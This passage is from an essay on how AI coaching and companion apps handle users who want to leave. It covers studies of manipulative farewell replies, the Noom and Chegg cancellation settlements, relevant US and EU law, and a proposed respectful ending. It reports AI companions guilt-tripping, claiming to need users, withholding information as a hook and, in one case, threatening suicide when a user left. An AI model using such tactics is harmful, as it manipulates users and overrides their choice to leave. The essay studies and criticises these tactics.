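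A third experiment found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it doesn't depend on much of a bond. But participants in these experiments said goodbye because a timer prompted them to, and people with their own reason to leave, such as a train to catch, may be harder to keep in the conversation.

People were later much more inclined to abandon an app that claimed to restrain them or to need them, and somewhat more inclined to abandon one that demanded an answer. The hint and the complaint about leaving too soon made no significant difference. The tactic that held people longest therefore did little to make them want to abandon the app, and an operator that waits for complaints may never discover that its app uses this tactic. Users may be better able to resist it if they know about it. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*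 (2026), a summary of the research for a webinar, adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people when they perceive an intent to manipulate them.

### Other evidence from companions

Apart from the team's own repeat of the hint experiment, the support comes from smaller studies of different kinds. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, most of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. One woman tried to end things with a Character.AI companion that had become possessive, and it replied that it would kill itself. Another user had created the character and based it on a mentally ill man in a book, so the company may not have written anything like that line. The experience still left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

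Another woman's story is closer to coaching. She had decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but its farewell made her second-guess the decision. A coach should welcome it when a satisfied user leaves because she no longer needs help.

Interviews with 16 people can't show how often this happens. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a set of safety tests, includes a dialogue in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite respects a user's wish to leave and hands over a receipt without delay. That shows models can let users go, but one example can't show that the problem has stopped. The apps in the 2025 audit may also have changed since, and De Freitas and colleagues couldn't tell whether the apps' replies came from training or instructions, or arose without the company or its designers intending them.

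### How far this applies to coaches

A companion app sells company, so keeping someone talking is close to the product, whereas a coach is supposed to produce a result outside the conversation, such as a recovered knee. The experiments also measured how long people took to leave a chat, not whether they kept a subscription or went back to a programme they had dropped.

The coach may also have a real reason to say more. "Before you go, one more thing" is a trick when Jessie has nothing to add, but the knee patient needs to hear about calf swelling. The coach can avoid the trick by giving the warning in the same message instead of announcing that it has one. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for unhealthy habits in AI models, similarly counts it as an engagement hook when a model deliberately withholds information it could give at once.

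Of the six apps, Flourish is the closest to a health coach. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time of the audit. Its clean record shows that a warm, supportive chatbot can let users leave. Because the study included only one such app, it is unclear whether its mission, its funding or the wording of its instructions explains that record.

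### Noom and Chegg

Two American cases involve companies that sell coaching and study help. Both concern payment, and both were settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

Noom sells a weight-loss programme with a two-week trial that turns into a paid membership. According to the complaint described in Kelley Drye's *Noom to Pay Over $60M to Cancel Automatic Renewal Suit* (2022), customers who wanted to cancel had to message their "coach", which was really a bot, and the bot then sent them to Apple's or Google's app store to finish cancelling. UNC School of Law's *Diet App Noom Agrees to Pay $56 Million To Settle Class Suit* reports that some users said that their coach didn't answer before the trial ran out and that they were then charged between $45 and $400. It also quotes a former Noom engineer, who said in the lawsuit that cancelling was "difficult by design".

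Noom agreed to pay $56 million, give $6 million in subscription credits and put a cancel button on each customer's account page. It denied wrongdoing, according to Fox Business' *Diet app Noom reaches $62M settlement over allegedly hard-to-cancel renewals*.

The cancel button matters more to AI coaching than the money does. According to the customers, Noom's bot mainly added delay. A language model in the same position could ask why the user wants to leave, answer each reason, and reuse what persuaded her to stay last time. If users can cancel only through the coach, its skill at persuasion becomes an obstacle, which is one more reason to let them cancel on the settings page.

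Chegg, which sells homework help and writing tools mostly to students, agreed in 2025 to pay $7.5 million to settle a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complaint. The FTC alleged that Chegg had buried its cancellation links and, since October 2020, had charged nearly 200,000 people after they asked to cancel. Subscription Insider's *Chegg to Pay $7.5 Million to Settle FTC Allegations* lists further obstacles, including compulsory surveys, repeated attempts to change people's minds and a preselected "pause" option. The settlement requires Chegg to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Announces $7.5 Million Settlement Over Cancellation Practices*.

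A pause is often the best thing a coach can offer a user who is unsure about quitting, provided the user chooses it. A tired runner, for example, may be glad of two weeks off. But a student who comes to cancel and clicks through a form with "pause" already ticked has agreed to future charges without meaning to.

### What the law requires in late 2026

American regulators use the term "negative option" for an arrangement in which a seller treats a customer's silence as consent to be charged (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining negative option billing*). In 2024 the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule for such contracts, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had made a procedural error in adopting it. The ruling brought back a 1973 rule that covers only prenotification plans, such as book clubs that send the next book unless a member declines it (Kelley Drye, *FTC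 Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*).

The FTC began again in March 2026 by asking for public comments. It may still either propose a rule or drop the matter, according to Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026).

In the meantime, companies must still follow the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which the court's decision left alone, according to BCLP's *I'm Not Dead Yet* (2026). ROSCA requires online sellers of negative options to disclose the terms clearly, get informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC brought the Chegg case partly under this law. Roughly 30 states have their own laws, according to Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026). New York City adopted click-to-cancel rules in July 2026, according to Bode's *click to cancel* (2026).

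If a runner tells her paid AI coach "I'm done," ROSCA entitles her to a simple way to stop paying, but it doesn't oblige the coach to stop telling her to run. It may not be clear whether she is asking to cancel her subscription, so the coach should tell her that ending the coaching doesn't cancel it and show her where to cancel. The knee patient pays nothing for her hospital's app, so these rules don't help her.

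The European Union's AI Act applies more directly to what a coach says. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. De Freitas and colleagues think that the farewell tactics count as manipulation under the Act. They may, but 82 lost seconds are unlikely to count as significant harm. A coach that invents a deadline to keep an injured runner training, and so contributes to a fracture, would be much more likely to break the ban.

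The Act's preamble says that the ban shouldn't affect lawful medical practices, such as physical rehabilitation, if they meet medical standards, including explicit consent. A hospital can therefore have its coach urge patients to keep going. Its case for the exemption would be weaker once a patient had withdrawn her consent.

American state laws on companion chatbots mostly deal with disclosure and user safety rather than how a chatbot responds when a user tries to leave. Karpas (2026) reports in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* that lawmakers in nearly every state have introduced bills on chatbot safety in the past two years, and that most of these bills concern disclosure rather than manipulative design. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion chatbots to tell users regularly that they aren't human. California's, in force since January 2026, requires a similar disclosure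 where users might be misled, and reminders to take a break for users the operator knows are minors. Both laws require a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts.

A recovery coach that remembers Ruth and asks about her feelings might fall under these laws, though an algebra tutor probably wouldn't. If the coach does, its operator has to be ready for a goodbye that suggests she may harm herself. For an ordinary goodbye, a reminder that the coach is software does little. Michal Luria, a researcher Karpas interviewed, says that nearly all users already know this and still respond socially.

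None of these laws clearly requires a coach to stop urging an adult to stay after they have said no, so the operator has to write that rule. An instruction to the model can't replace a working cancel button.

### A good ending

Suppose the runner is dropping her plan for good. After one question to establish that she means the plan, the coach might write:

> I've ended your 10-kilometre plan and switched off its reminders. Your subscription is separate and renews on the 14th, but you can cancel it on this page. Your runs are in the attached file. If you start again, I suggest beginning with shorter runs than your last ones.

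The coach needs to ask what the user wants to stop only if her message doesn't make that clear. If she doesn't answer, it should still stop urging her and show her how to close the rest.

The message mentions one risk, restarting too hard, because it is real and she can act on it. For someone who jogs for fun, stopping poses no danger that needs a warning. If a coach always finds something to warn about, the warning becomes another way of asking "are you sure?"

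She should get a copy of her records in a form that she, another app or a physiotherapist can read. The summary should list what she did, which was 31 runs, the longest seven kilometres. It shouldn't include "You were so close", which would be a retention tactic even if it were true. She should also be able to have the company delete its copy.

Switching off the reminders has to cover marketing emails from other departments too. The runner won't care which team sent "We miss you".

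Telling a user she can come back is harder than it looks, because even a friendly invitation can pressure her. *EUDAIMONIA* rightly lists "come back anytime" among its engagement hooks. A plain fact works better, such as that her file will open in the app if she returns. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, similarly advises designers to let conversations end naturally and to show no neediness or distress when users disengage.

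Only the tone of the farewell has experimental support. People who got a neutral goodbye from Jessie left after about 16 seconds, sooner than people who got any of the manipulative replies. No trial appears to have tested the other steps, alone or together: the question about what the user is stopping, the single warning, the handover, the end of all prompts or the way back. An operator could easily run one by randomly assigning departing users to this ending or its usual one, then asking them a month later whether the app had done what they wanted and whether they felt pressured to stay.

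Research on how AI relationships end is only indirectly helpful here. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed about 800 Reddit posts about companions that users had lost or left. People who ended things themselves showed more closure than those whose companion changed or disappeared, though they may have been readier to leave. The paper found that no major platform had designed an ending, and its own designs are mock-ups. One is a companion whose limited lifespan is clear from the first day. AI coaches could easily borrow that idea, because a twelve-week plan already has a last week, and a user who reaches it can leave without quitting.

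Some people will come back. The woman who deleted Replika after her exam logged in again years later, and it told her that it had been so long and that it had missed her. A coach should instead first ask a returning runner what she would like to do now. It shouldn't just reopen the old plan, since she may have a new goal and will have lost some fitness.
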